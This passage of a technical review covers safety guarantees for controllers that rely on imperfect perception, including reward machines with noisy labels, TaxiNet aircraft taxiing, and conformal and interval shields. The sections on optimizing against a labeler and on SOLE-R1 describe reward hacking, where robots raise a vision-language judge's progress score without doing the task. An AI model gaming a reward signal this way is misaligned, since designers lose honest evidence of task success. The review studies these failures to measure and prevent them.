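Training several world models and checking whether they disagree is one way to detect a faulty one. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The models' predictions still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. When the two differ, their filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts as if the worst one were true. This kept the car from crashing, and on a real robot arm it prevented many failures that other filters missed.

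They describe the method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. It also compares two learned quantities, the prediction and the encoder's output. In the maze of Mootz and colleagues, neither would include the block, so the two could match perfectly while the ball rolled into it.

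## Reward machines whose events are guessed

A shield evaluates an action using the current scene and what may follow from it. Many tasks also depend on what has already happened. A delivery robot should head home only if it has picked up the package, and its camera may not show whether it has. Designers can express such a task as a reward machine, a small automaton that rewards a learning agent when named events occur in the right order. A labeling function determines when those events have occurred. Because the automaton's state depends on past events, one wrong label can also make later rewards wrong.

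### A machine with a memory

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mining robot on a grid. The robot must dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot in the bottom left corner. Its reward machine has two working states.

| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gold yet | Robot digs up gold | Has gold | 0 |
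| No gold yet | Robot reaches depot | End | 0 |
| Has gold | Robot reaches depot | End | 1 |

The reward for reaching the depot depends only on the robot's position and the machine's state, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can handle the task if they receive both. When the labels are correct, the robot learns to dig for gold in the first state and drive to the depot in the second. Engineers can also translate many temporal-logic rules into reward machines, so they can use a specification as the training goal instead of enforcing it with a shield.

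The robot always knows its position and recognizes the depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The four cells in the rightmost column contain gold. Two cells in the second column, much closer to the depot, contain worthless pyrite. A labeler gives each of the six cells a probability of containing gold, including 0.6 and 0.3 for the two pyrite cells.

### Three ways to track the machine

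Without true labels, the robot has to estimate which state the machine is in. The simplest method rounds each label's probability to yes or no and moves the machine accordingly. A single dig in the 0.6 cell then puts the machine in "has gold", and no later event puts it back.

Independent belief updating instead keeps a probability for each state of the machine. If b is the probability of "has gold" before a dig and p is the labeler's probability for the cell, the probability after the dig is b + (1 − b)p. After k digs in the 0.3 cell, the probability is 1 − 0.7^k.

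| Digs in the 0.3 cell | Probability of "has gold" by independent updating | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The formula is right for digs in different cells whose contents are unrelated. One dig in each pyrite cell, for example, gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. But either every dig in a given cell yields gold or none does, so the second dig adds no information. (Combining different sensors on one vehicle raises a similar question about independence.)

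The third method, temporal dependency modeling, predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history. In the mining example, it updates the probability only the first time the robot digs in a cell. In larger environments, Li and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, and train it on recorded runs and the machine's true states. Someone must supply those true states, and the network is tied to one task, whereas a labeler for "gold" can serve any task that involves gold. The network may also never learn to track an event that is very rare in the recordings.

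Improving the labeler does not always make the simpler methods correct. A perfect labeler makes all three methods correct if the agent can observe everything relevant. Otherwise, Li and colleagues prove that only the third can be correct in general. Their counterexample to independent updating amounts to a coin under a cover, with a machine that advances if the coin shows heads. While the coin is covered, the right probability that the machine has advanced is 0.5. If the cover is lifted and the coin shows tails, the right probability falls to zero, but independent updating cannot lower the 0.5 because the machine has no transition back.

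### What the trained agents did

Two further environments tested the methods on images. In Traffic Light, an agent drives through an intersection to pick up a package and then drives home. If it runs a red light, it receives a penalty once it gets home. Its only camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it drives through in reverse. In Kitchen, a household robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of already being done at the start, but the robot can't see which ones are until it enters the kitchen. The robot loses a little reward for opening the door and for each chore it does.

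| Tracking method | Gold mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust each label | Digs in the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Enters and does the chores |
| Independent updating | Digs in the same cells repeatedly | Waits for green | Wanders around outside and leaves the chores undone |
| Predict from history | Digs in several different cells | Waits for green | Enters and does the chores |

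*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, explains the two failures on images. The traffic light is red less than half the time, so the best yes-or-no guess for an unseen light is always "not red". An agent that relies on this guess can reverse through the intersection any number of times without the machine recording a violation.

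In Kitchen, independent updating treats every step outside the door as a new one-in-three chance that the dishes are clean. After t steps, it gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)^t that they are clean, which is 98% after ten steps. The probability it gives that all three chores are done is then about 95%, while the correct probability is 1 in 27, or about 4%. The agent that rounded its labels did better here only because its error was harmless. Each chore had less than a 50% chance of being done, so the agent treated them all as undone and went in to look.

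The method of combining the labels over time caused these two failures. Li and colleagues ruled out unfamiliar images as the cause by repeatedly retraining the labelers on data from the agents' own runs.

The agents also received the true rewards during training, so they were not rewarded for false beliefs, but the beliefs still misled them. The mining robot, for instance, estimated an action's value by averaging its value across the machine's states, weighted by their probabilities. Each further dig in the same cell raised the weight on "has gold", which raised the estimated value.

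### Optimizing against a labeler

A labeler's error rate in use depends on where the agent spends its time:

error rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of time spent there × error rate there)

Testers measure a labeler's accuracy on a sample of behavior, often random. Training then changes how often each situation occurs, even if the labeler stays the same. Any new policy does this to some extent, but a policy trained to collect reward moves toward situations that look rewarding, including those that look rewarding only because the labeler is wrong.

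In the mining grid, rounding the probabilities gives a wrong label in just one of the six cells. A robot that dug equally often in every cell would get a wrong label on 17% of its digs. But the trained robot typically dug in that one cell, which was close to the depot, and left, so every "gold" label it acted on in those runs was wrong.

The pressure is stronger when the labels also determine the reward, because a mistake in the agent's favor then directly increases its reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward signal is flawed from cases where the environment has a bug or a missing constraint. A mislabeled event is a flaw in the reward signal, although the written rule may be exactly what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026)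 argues that agents drift toward reward hacking because producing features that score well is often easier than doing the task.

In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots tried to learn 40 manipulation tasks from scratch, mostly in simulation. Their only reward was a vision-language model's running estimate of progress from video. The robots reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Google's Gemini. These general-purpose models failed mainly because the robots found behavior that raised the estimated progress without completing the task. A common mistake was giving partial credit when an object was near its target or lined up with it.

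Schroeder and colleagues trained a much smaller model specifically for this job, and robots that learned from it reached 50% on 24 tasks. The model's failures more often came from rewards too flat or noisy to learn from than from false reports of success. Its training videos included clumsy and partly reversed attempts, and a version trained only on expert demonstrations was substantially easier to exploit. Expert demonstrations rarely include the near misses that a robot often produces when it is rewarded for looking successful. Schroeder and colleagues still warn that policies can exploit the improved model's errors and that physical robots need separate safety mechanisms.

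Optimization can also reduce label errors. In a third environment of Li and colleagues, a robot car had to reach a pillar of a named color and then enter a portal. On recorded random driving, only the history-based method tracked the reward machine accurately, yet agents trained with any of the three methods did well. The labels were least certain near the distance at which a pillar counted as reached, and a trained car could avoid that uncertainty by driving closer. Here, the error rate on random driving overestimated the errors after training. Whether such a test overestimates or underestimates them depends on whether the labeler's mistakes hinder or help the agent, which the test does not reveal.

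### General-purpose models as labelers

Training a classifier for every event takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried general-purpose models that answer questions about images. In 2024, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then a leading model, pictures of the Traffic Light grid and asked for the color of the agent's cell. Using its answers, they could track the reward machine's state nearly as well as with a network trained on true labels. But the pictures came from recordings of random driving, so no agent could learn where GPT-4o was wrong.

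In *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Yang, Neary and Topcu (2024) tried to attach a guarantee to such labels. GPT-4 wrote the steps for crossing a road at a traffic light, and a program turned them into an automaton that controls the crossing. A model checker, software that examines every possible run of a model, then proved that the controller never crosses unless "green" is true. The labels came from an object detector that can search an image for anything named in words. A score above 0.45 counted as true and one below 0.2 as false. For scores in between, the controller stayed where it was. In one test, the detector labeled a red light green with a score of 0.4, so the controller waited.

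On a set of driving images, 98.3% of the "true" verdicts and 97.5% of the "false" ones were correct. If the proof holds whenever all verdicts are correct, and the controller uses at most N of them, then

chance that the specification holds ≥ min(0.983, 0.975)^N = 0.975^N

| Verdicts used | Guaranteed chance of obeying the rule |
|---|---|
| 5 (the road-crossing example) | 88% |
| 28 | 49% |
| 100 | 8% |

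A controller that checks the light ten times a second uses 100 verdicts in ten seconds. The bound shows how quickly a guarantee decays when it rests on repeated guesses, but it relies on several assumptions. Multiplying the accuracies assumes the errors are independent. Without that assumption, the guaranteed chance for N verdicts is 1 − 0.025N, which is 87.5% for five verdicts and zero for 40. The test images must also come from the same distribution as the images in use.

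Another weakness is that 98.3% is the share of "true" verdicts that were correct, across crosswalks, traffic lights and cars, whereas safety at the crossing depends on how often the detector reports "green" when the light is red. If 90% of the lights in a test set were green, a detector that always reported "green" would be right in 90% of its verdicts but wrong about every red light.

By late 2026, language models could write the reward machine as well. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, list the relevant events and build a machine from a plain-English task description. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert. The same model then labeled the images. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, its accuracy varied widely from one event to another.

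| Event | Frames in which it is true | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Window is unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| Drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| Window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |

On the last question, the model did worse than always answering "no", which would have been right 63.9% of the time. Its instructions described how an open window looks in this scene. A designer who read only the overall accuracy of 85.7% would not have known which rules were safe to write.

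Parac, Ardon and colleagues compensated with a more careful belief update. The update uses the labeler's measured rates of misses and false alarms for each event, and constraints that the language model derives from a description of the scene. For example, the drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so a false "drawer open" can't advance the machine while the drawer is locked. The table gives the trained robot's success rate.

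| Task | Trust each label | Independent updating | Careful update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |
| Close drawer and window, then lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |

The careful update made up for the poor labels in three of the four tasks. It needs some true labels to estimate the rates of misses and false alarms. It also treats errors in successive frames as independent, but errors in the robot recordings were linked, because Gemma labeled only every tenth frame and Parac, Ardon and colleagues filled in the labels between.

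These results provide little evidence about optimization against the labeler. The robot-arm policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they could not try new behavior and discover what the model mislabels. The agents that learned by trial and error did so in a simple grid world, where a classifier trained on Gemma's labels was almost perfect. Small errors would have mattered even there. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped 2% of the grid labels at random, agents that treated every label as correct succeeded in 55% of attempts at a task with ordering rules, down from 99%. Agents that used the careful update succeeded in 79%.

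### Learning the machine from noisy labels

All the methods so far start from a correct reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, October 2026) presents Prob-IRM, which learns the machine too. Prob-IRM receives uncertain labels, but it is told for certain when a run has ended and whether the agent succeeded.

One of its tasks is to fetch coffee and take it to an office on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. Prob-IRM first turns each sensor reading into a probability. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Coffee is so rare that a positive reading still means only a 65% chance of coffee:

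0.99 × 2/108 ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The method uses these probabilities to draw ten possible event histories for each run. A logic-learning program then looks for a short machine that accepts the histories of successful runs and rejects those of failed ones. The program may leave some histories unexplained, but each one adds a penalty, which is higher for histories that come up often. The agent trains with the resulting machine. If its beliefs at the end of the runs disagree too much with the actual outcomes, the program searches for a new machine.

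When a positive reading was 90% reliable, agents using Prob-IRM solved all the grid tasks about as well as agents with a handwritten machine. An older method that treated every label as correct did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. At 80% reliability, Prob-IRM handled sequences of up to three locations, but did worse at four and far worse at five. The program needs some error-free histories to learn from, and these become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. If each of five events has an 80% chance of being labeled correctly, all five are right in only 33% of runs.

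Prob-IRM uses independent updating, so it has the same problem as the repeated digs example. Parac and colleagues describe an agent that keeps walking into a wall and therefore stays where it is. The calculated probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the agent has gained no new information. They report that this had little practical effect in their experiments, and they reject the history-based remedy because it requires true labels for training.

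The risk may be greater elsewhere, because Prob-IRM's basic reward is the rise in the agent's probability of having succeeded minus the rise in its probability of having failed. If the sensor misclassifies a cell as the office, and standing on that cell raises the probability of having succeeded at every step, the agent is rewarded for standing there.

In one experiment, the learned machine worked better than the correct handwritten one. With several noisy sensors, the handwritten machine accumulated a little false probability of "task finished" at each step, which could end a run too early. The learned machine accumulated it more slowly. This is useful for training, but the learned machine had partly adapted to the sensors' faults, so anyone who read it as a statement of the task, or tried to prove something about it, would be working with a rule shaped by those faults.

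A learned machine can also omit a requirement. Suppose the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine, and the agent always picks up coffee there. Every successful run then includes both events, so the shortest machine that fits the data checks only for the office. Like a reasoning shortcut, this machine gives the right answer on everything observed so far. If somebody later opens a second door to the office, the machine will reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

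## An aircraft taxiing by camera

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers a plane along the centerline of a taxiway by camera, whereas researchers designed most of the scenes in the previous sections to test their own methods. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to establish a guarantee for TaxiNet or close copies of it. The task is simple by the standards of autonomous driving because the plane moves slowly along a painted line and the models include no other traffic. But the network that processes the images is often wrong, so any useful guarantee has to deal with label errors directly.

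### The taxiing loop

A camera on the right wing faces forward. The network uses each image to estimate how far the plane is to the left or right of the centerline and the angle between its heading and the line. A handwritten controller turns these two estimates into a steering command. The plane moves, and the loop repeats with a new image.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a control law for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 meters per second. The steering angle is −0.74 times the estimated offset minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error, so a plane that appears to be right of the line steers left. If the network outputs zero for both estimates, the plane goes straight ahead regardless of its actual position.

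Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which tested TaxiNet in 30-second runs in a flight simulator. Later work mostly checks looser limits. The plane must stay on the taxiway, within 8 meters of the centerline, and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it, because a larger angle would make the plane hard to maneuver.

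### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

The picture a plane's camera will take can't be calculated from the plane's position alone, because it also depends on the light, the weather and the camera itself. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this calculation by replacing the camera and the network in the model with a table of error rates. For each true position, the table gives the probability of each position the network might report.

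To keep the table small, they divided the offset into five ranges (far left, left, center, right, far right) and the heading into three (left, straight, right). They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled images and counted its outputs. These are the counts for heading.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
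| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

About 70% of the reports are correct. Dividing each count by its row's total gives a probability. For a plane heading straight, the probability of a correct report is 4,748 / 7,035, or 0.675. The offset reports are correct 62% of the time and are worst where accuracy matters most. When the plane was far to the left, the network placed it on the centerline in 38% of the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the network is most accurate near the centerline because most of its training images came from there.

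With this table, the whole loop is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A model checker can then compute the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The computation took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

A reader can work out two steps by hand from the published model. The plane starts on the centerline, heading straight. The controller should do nothing, but it turns right if the network labels the plane as heading left or left of the line, unless other errors cancel this out. According to the table, the chance of a right turn is 27%. After that turn, the plane is right of the line and heading right. Another right turn would take it past the 35-degree limit. The chance of one is 3.7%, almost entirely because the network labels the heading as "left" in 10.7% of the images in which the plane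 is heading right. The chance of failing this way within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In reality, a shadow that makes the network output "left" for one image will often still be there in the next. If every misreading lasted for two images, the chance of failure in the example would be 27% instead of 1%. Clustered errors are more dangerous here than in a system that fails at the first error, because it usually takes a second wrong turn to cause a failure.

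### Rejecting suspicious images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried filtering the images. They used a program to find patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied large errors (more than 1 meter or 5 degrees) on a separate set of 5,554 images. While the plane is moving, a check rejects any image that produces one of these patterns, and the camera takes another.

Of the 11,108 images, 82% passed. Among those, the heading reports were 76% accurate, up from 70%, and the offset reports were 66% accurate, up from 62%. The loop magnifies these small gains. In the example above, the chance of a wrong first turn falls to 24% and the chance of a second to 1.8%, so the two-step risk drops from about 1% to 0.4%.

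The system aborts if ten readings in a row fail the check. In the model, a single reading has a 17.9% chance of failing, so the chance of ten failures in a row is a few in a hundred million. This again assumes that the readings are independent, but a camera with glare on its lens will probably fail the check ten times in a row.

The analysis also assumes no distribution shift between the 11,108 sample images and those in use. Even without such a shift, the probabilities are only estimates. The table has a zero for planes heading left that the network reports as heading right, but 2,101 images without that error are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a second tool to compute confidence intervals for the risk. Within a two-hour limit, the tool could handle a horizon of at most four steps, and only when they left out transitions they had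 never observed. The data are least informative about those transitions, although including them made little difference over three steps, the longest horizon for which they could compare.

### Acting on a set of positions

The error table helps measure the plane's risk, but only the image filter reduces it. A shield could also reduce it, but an ordinary shield looks up a single state and assumes it is correct. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, by Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, instead gives the shield a set of possible states, chosen so that the true one is probably among them.

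The sets come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single answers with sets that contain the true answer at a known rate. In a standard version, a developer takes labeled images that the network has not trained on, called calibration images, and records the probability the network gave the true answer for each. Suppose that probability was at least 0.1 in about 95% of the images. The prediction for a new image is then the set of all answers that the network gives a probability of at least 0.1. If it gives 0.62 to "heading right", 0.32 to "heading left" and 0.06 to "straight", the set contains right and left.

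The guarantee is

P(the true state is in the predicted set) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the developer chooses, here 5%. The argument needs no assumptions about the network. It needs only that the new image and the calibration images be exchangeable, which means that any order of them would have been equally likely. The new image is then no more likely than any other to be among the hardest 5%. A poor network still gets a valid guarantee, but its sets are large.

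The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. The movement rules in Păsăreanu and colleagues' model illustrate this for a plane near the right edge of the taxiway.

| True state | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far right, heading right | safe | leaves the taxiway | turns too far |
| Far right, heading straight | safe | safe | leaves the taxiway |
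| Far right, heading left | turns too far | safe | safe |

If the set contains the states in the top two rows, the shield allows only a left turn, which is correct in both. If it contains the states in the top and bottom rows, no action is safe in both, so the plane is in a stuck state. Such sets are likely because TaxiNet confuses right and left headings.

### Why even the local guarantee is missing

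Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues want to guarantee that an action the shield allows is safe with probability at least 1 − α. As with the drone's probabilistic shields, "safe" assumes the safest possible actions afterward, but here it also assumes perfect perception from then on. The guarantee seems to follow directly, since an action that is safe for every state in the set is safe for the true state whenever the set contains it.

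The method collects its calibration images from an unshielded plane that acts at random, but the shielded plane visits different places. The 95% is an average over the places in the calibration data, so it may not hold for the shielded plane. Suppose the predicted set contains the true state for 99% of images taken near the centerline and 59% of those taken near the edge. If one calibration image in ten comes from near the edge, the average is 95%. For a plane that spends half its time near the edge, the set would contain the true state only 79% of the time.

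One could run the shielded plane, collect new images along its path, and calibrate again, but the new calibration would change the sets, and therefore the shield's decisions and the path. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues propose repeating the procedure and leave to future work the question of whether this would establish the guarantee. They claim neither the local guarantee nor a global one for the whole trip.

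They do prove a global theorem for planes with perfect perception. If the shield tolerates a risk of λ for each action, the chance of reaching an unsafe state in n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n, provided the plane never gets stuck. With λ at 10% and 20 steps, the bound is 88%. It is weak even when every label is right, because the tolerated risk accumulates with each step.

The tests used a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway in place of a plane, with a network trained on part of a 5,500-image dataset. Raising the required coverage from 95% to 99% and above made failures rarer but enlarged the sets, so the robot got stuck much more often.

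### Bounds on the error rates

A set of possible states leaves out useful information. If a plane was heading left a moment ago and has since gone straight, a report of "right" is probably wrong, but a shield that uses only the latest image cannot account for that. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, a 2026 paper by Scarbro and Mangal, returns to the table of error rates and combines it with the plane's history.

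The method replaces each rate in the table with an interval wide enough to allow for the limited number of test images. With 7,035 images of planes heading straight, a 95% interval for the 0.675 entry runs from about 0.66 to 0.69. Only 398 images show a plane offset far to the left, and the network recognized 101 of them, so the interval for that rate runs from about 0.21 to 0.30. The intervals have to be somewhat wider than these to cover every true rate in the table at once with high confidence.

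The shield then keeps track of its belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and report. Because the error rates are intervals, each update produces a whole set of beliefs. A two-state example from the paper can be put in taxiing terms. Suppose the plane is either left or right of the line, and the probability of "left" is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports "left". It does so 70% to 90% of the time when the plane is on the left, and 20% to 40% of the time when it is on the right. The lowest probability of "left" compatible with all this is

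0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. The shield allows an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least β under every belief in the set, so it uses the lowest value. An action that is safe only on the left passes if β is 0.5 and fails if β is 0.6.

The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, because each update can multiply its corners. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler, slightly larger shape. This is cautious, because the extra beliefs can only rule actions out. Each taxiing decision took about 83 milliseconds, compared with about 9 microseconds for a shield that tracks a single belief. The method was too slow to use on the two largest of their four test problems.

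### A guarantee of 36%

The guarantee concerns a trip of H steps and has two layers. With high confidence in the intervals,

P(the plane stays in the safe states for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H.

Here γ is the lowest probability that an action acceptable under perfect perception keeps the plane in the safe states. In the taxiing model γ is 1, so perception is the only source of uncertainty in the guarantee. The table compares the 20-step guarantee with results from 200 simulated runs at each setting.

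| β | Guaranteed chance of staying safe | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4% | 56.5% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 74.5% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 66.0% |

Even the strictest setting guarantees only a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance that a run will succeed. This is a lower bound, because the proof assumes that perception is as bad as the shield tolerates at every step, and in practice it usually isn't. But the observed rates aren't guaranteed, and they come from a simulation that uses the same intervals as the shield.

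To guarantee 99% over 20 steps, β would have to be 0.9995. A network that gets three headings in ten wrong will seldom support that much certainty, so a shield with that threshold would block nearly every action.

### Failing or getting stuck

A shield can avoid failures by refusing to move, so a low failure rate means little until we know how often the plane gets stuck. In their main taxiing test, Scarbro and Mangal used the error data from Boeing's TaxiNet to compare several shields, each at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

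| Shield, main test | Failed | Stuck | Completed 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the latest report only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Requires safety in every possible state | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Tracks one belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Tracks a set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The shield in the second row ignores probabilities and only keeps a list of the states that are still possible given the history. TaxiNet makes so many kinds of error that this list nearly always contains states that need opposite actions. The aircraft can complete a trip only if the shield weighs the states by probability. With a different threshold, the single-belief shield completed 63% of its runs, more than the shield with a set of beliefs ever did, but it failed in 36%.

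A separate experiment compared these shields with the conformal one. It used the images of the simulated robot instead of Boeing's data, so its figures cannot go in the same table.

| Shield, conformal comparison | Failed | Stuck | Completed 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks one belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Tracks a set of beliefs | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
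| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |

At 99.5% coverage, the conformal shield has by far the lowest failure rate, but mostly because its runs get stuck and end before they can fail. Of the runs that did not get stuck, 86% failed.

A crude benchmark for these results is to use the single-belief shield on a random 27% of trips and leave the plane parked for the rest. About 12.5% of all trips then fail and 77% go nowhere, which is slightly better than the conformal shield does. The set of beliefs does not beat this kind of mixture in the conformal comparison either, but it does in the main test. There, parking enough trips to cut failures to 25.5% would leave about 30% going nowhere, compared with 21.5% for the set of beliefs.

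How serious it is to get stuck depends on what the vehicle is doing. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues suggest that a stuck system might take another reading, stop, or call a human operator. Any of these is usually acceptable for a plane on a taxiway, but a plane about to land can do none of them. Neither experiment comes close to a usable taxiing system. Failing in a quarter of 20-step trips is far too often, and Scarbro and colleagues attribute this to the network, whose reports leave several positions plausible. A shield cannot supply information that the camera images or the network failed to provide.

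### New routes and new images

The conformal and interval shields react differently to two kinds of distribution shift that can occur after testing. Scarbro and Mangal call it control-based shift when a new policy changes how often the plane is in each position, and deployment shift when the images from a given position change, for instance because it is raining or a crew has repainted the line.

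Control-based shift undermines the conformal guarantee, as the example with the edge of the taxiway showed. Error rates for each position are more robust. If the network misreads 62% of the images from one position, it will still misread 62% of them under a policy that visits the position twice as often. Interval shields can therefore use test data from one policy to protect a plane that follows another. The protection is incomplete because each "position" in the table is a range. The error rate may differ between a policy that keeps the plane near the outer end of the "far right" range and one that keeps it near the inner end.

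Deployment shift changes the true rates. Scarbro and Mangal present the intervals as a partial defense, since the intervals allow the true rates to differ from the measured ones. But the width of an interval depends only on the number of test images. With 7,035 images, it is about two percentage points wide, and a foggy morning could easily move the rate by more. Collecting more images in good weather would narrow the interval, so the shield would tolerate less change in the weather. To guard against fog, a tester has to include images taken in fog or widen the intervals by judgment, and the statistical guarantee does not determine how much to widen them.

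Conformal sets have the same weakness. Methods exist for adjusting them to known kinds of distribution shift, but a changed camera image does not come with a description of how it changed. The comparison between the two kinds of shield assumed no distribution shift, so it did not test this.

### What a network verifier proves

All the methods above estimate how often the network is wrong. Verification tools can also prove statements about the network itself, without any sampling. They usually prove local robustness, a property that even a network that always reports "no pedestrian" would have. For a network such as TaxiNet, whose outputs are numbers, the tool shows for a given image x that

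if no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε, then N(x′) differs from N(x) by at most δ,

where N is the network, and ε and δ are small numbers that the user chooses.

The true position does not appear in the statement. Suppose the plane is 6 meters right of the line and the network reports an offset of zero. With δ at 0.2 meters, a successful proof shows that the network also reports an offset between −0.2 and 0.2 meters for every nearby image, and all of those answers are wrong by about 6 meters. If somebody has measured the position for the original image and found the report correct, the proof extends that finding to the neighboring images, as long as the true position is the same for all of them. This is useful for a test set, but nobody has measured the true position for most of the images a moving plane's camera takes.

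Making ε large enough to cover all the images the plane's camera might take doesn't help either. Such a neighborhood would contain images taken with the plane in other positions, for which the output should be different, so a network that satisfied the requirement would be wrong about some of them.

A taxiing aircraft's controller also acts on many images in sequence. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that robustness around single images does not establish how the system behaves over several steps. They instead used verification tools to search for the most likely sequence of small image disturbances that makes a taxiing plane fail. Their method found more likely sequences than the simpler searches they compared it with. It can show that a system is unsafe, but finding no such sequence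 would not prove that the system is safe.

To prove something about the whole loop, a verifier needs a mathematical model of the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* trains a second network to generate images of the view from the wing. Joined to the perception network, it forms a single network that maps the true position to the estimated one and that a tool can analyze. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications this required. The researchers shrank color images of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 by 16. They also replaced their first image generator with a smaller one that imitates it. The smaller generator has four inputs: the offset, the heading and two numbers that must account for every other difference between images.

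A proof of this kind covers every image the generator can produce, but only a comparison with real images can show whether those include the images a real camera takes. For landing, *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses camera geometry instead of a trained generator, which makes the link between position and image exact for an idealized view of the runway. Research on better substitutes for the camera continues, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still has TaxiNet among its test cases.

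### Perception contracts

Rueß and Burton's requirement on perception networks allows wrong labels that still lead to a safe action. Such labels are common in Păsăreanu and colleagues' model. When the plane is far to the right and heading right, only a left turn is safe. The network gives this state the correct label only 18% of the time, but the controller also turns left for other labels, including "right, heading right" and "far right, heading straight". As a result, 80% of the labels the network gives this state lead to a left turn.

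Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, turn a requirement of this kind into a formula that a program can check. They start with a controller proved safe under perfect perception and with the proof's invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A perception contract is a formula that relates the true state to perception's estimate of it. Whenever the two satisfy the formula, a controller that acts on the estimate still preserves the invariant in the true state. They prove that the system is safe if the environment behaves as the model allows and every estimate satisfies the contract.

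They tried this on a car that follows its lane by camera and on a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. For the car, they collected 24,144 simulated images with known positions and divided the positions into 40 regions. In each region, a learning program proposes a contract that fits the estimates for the sample images, and a solver looks for a pair that satisfies the contract but breaks the invariant. If the solver finds one, the program revises the contract.

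One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 meters left of the center and already pointing back toward it. Its formula limits errors that make the car seem closer to the center, or more sharply turned toward it, than it is. Such errors would make the controller steer too little. The formula sets no such limit on errors in the other direction, which make the controller steer back harder. A fixed error bound like the ε in Hunt and colleagues' collision guard would limit errors in both directions equally and forbid some harmless estimates.

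The original invariant was too strict because it required the car to get closer to the center at every step. When the car is almost there, the slightest error puts it on the wrong side. Astorga and colleagues relaxed the condition near the center, where there is no danger of leaving the lane. The sample images then caused no violations in 30 of the 40 regions, and the program found contracts for all 30. In the other ten, some of the network's estimates were already unsafe, typically when the car was near the edge of the lane and facing outward. A contract for such a region can describe which estimates are acceptable, but the network is known to violate it.

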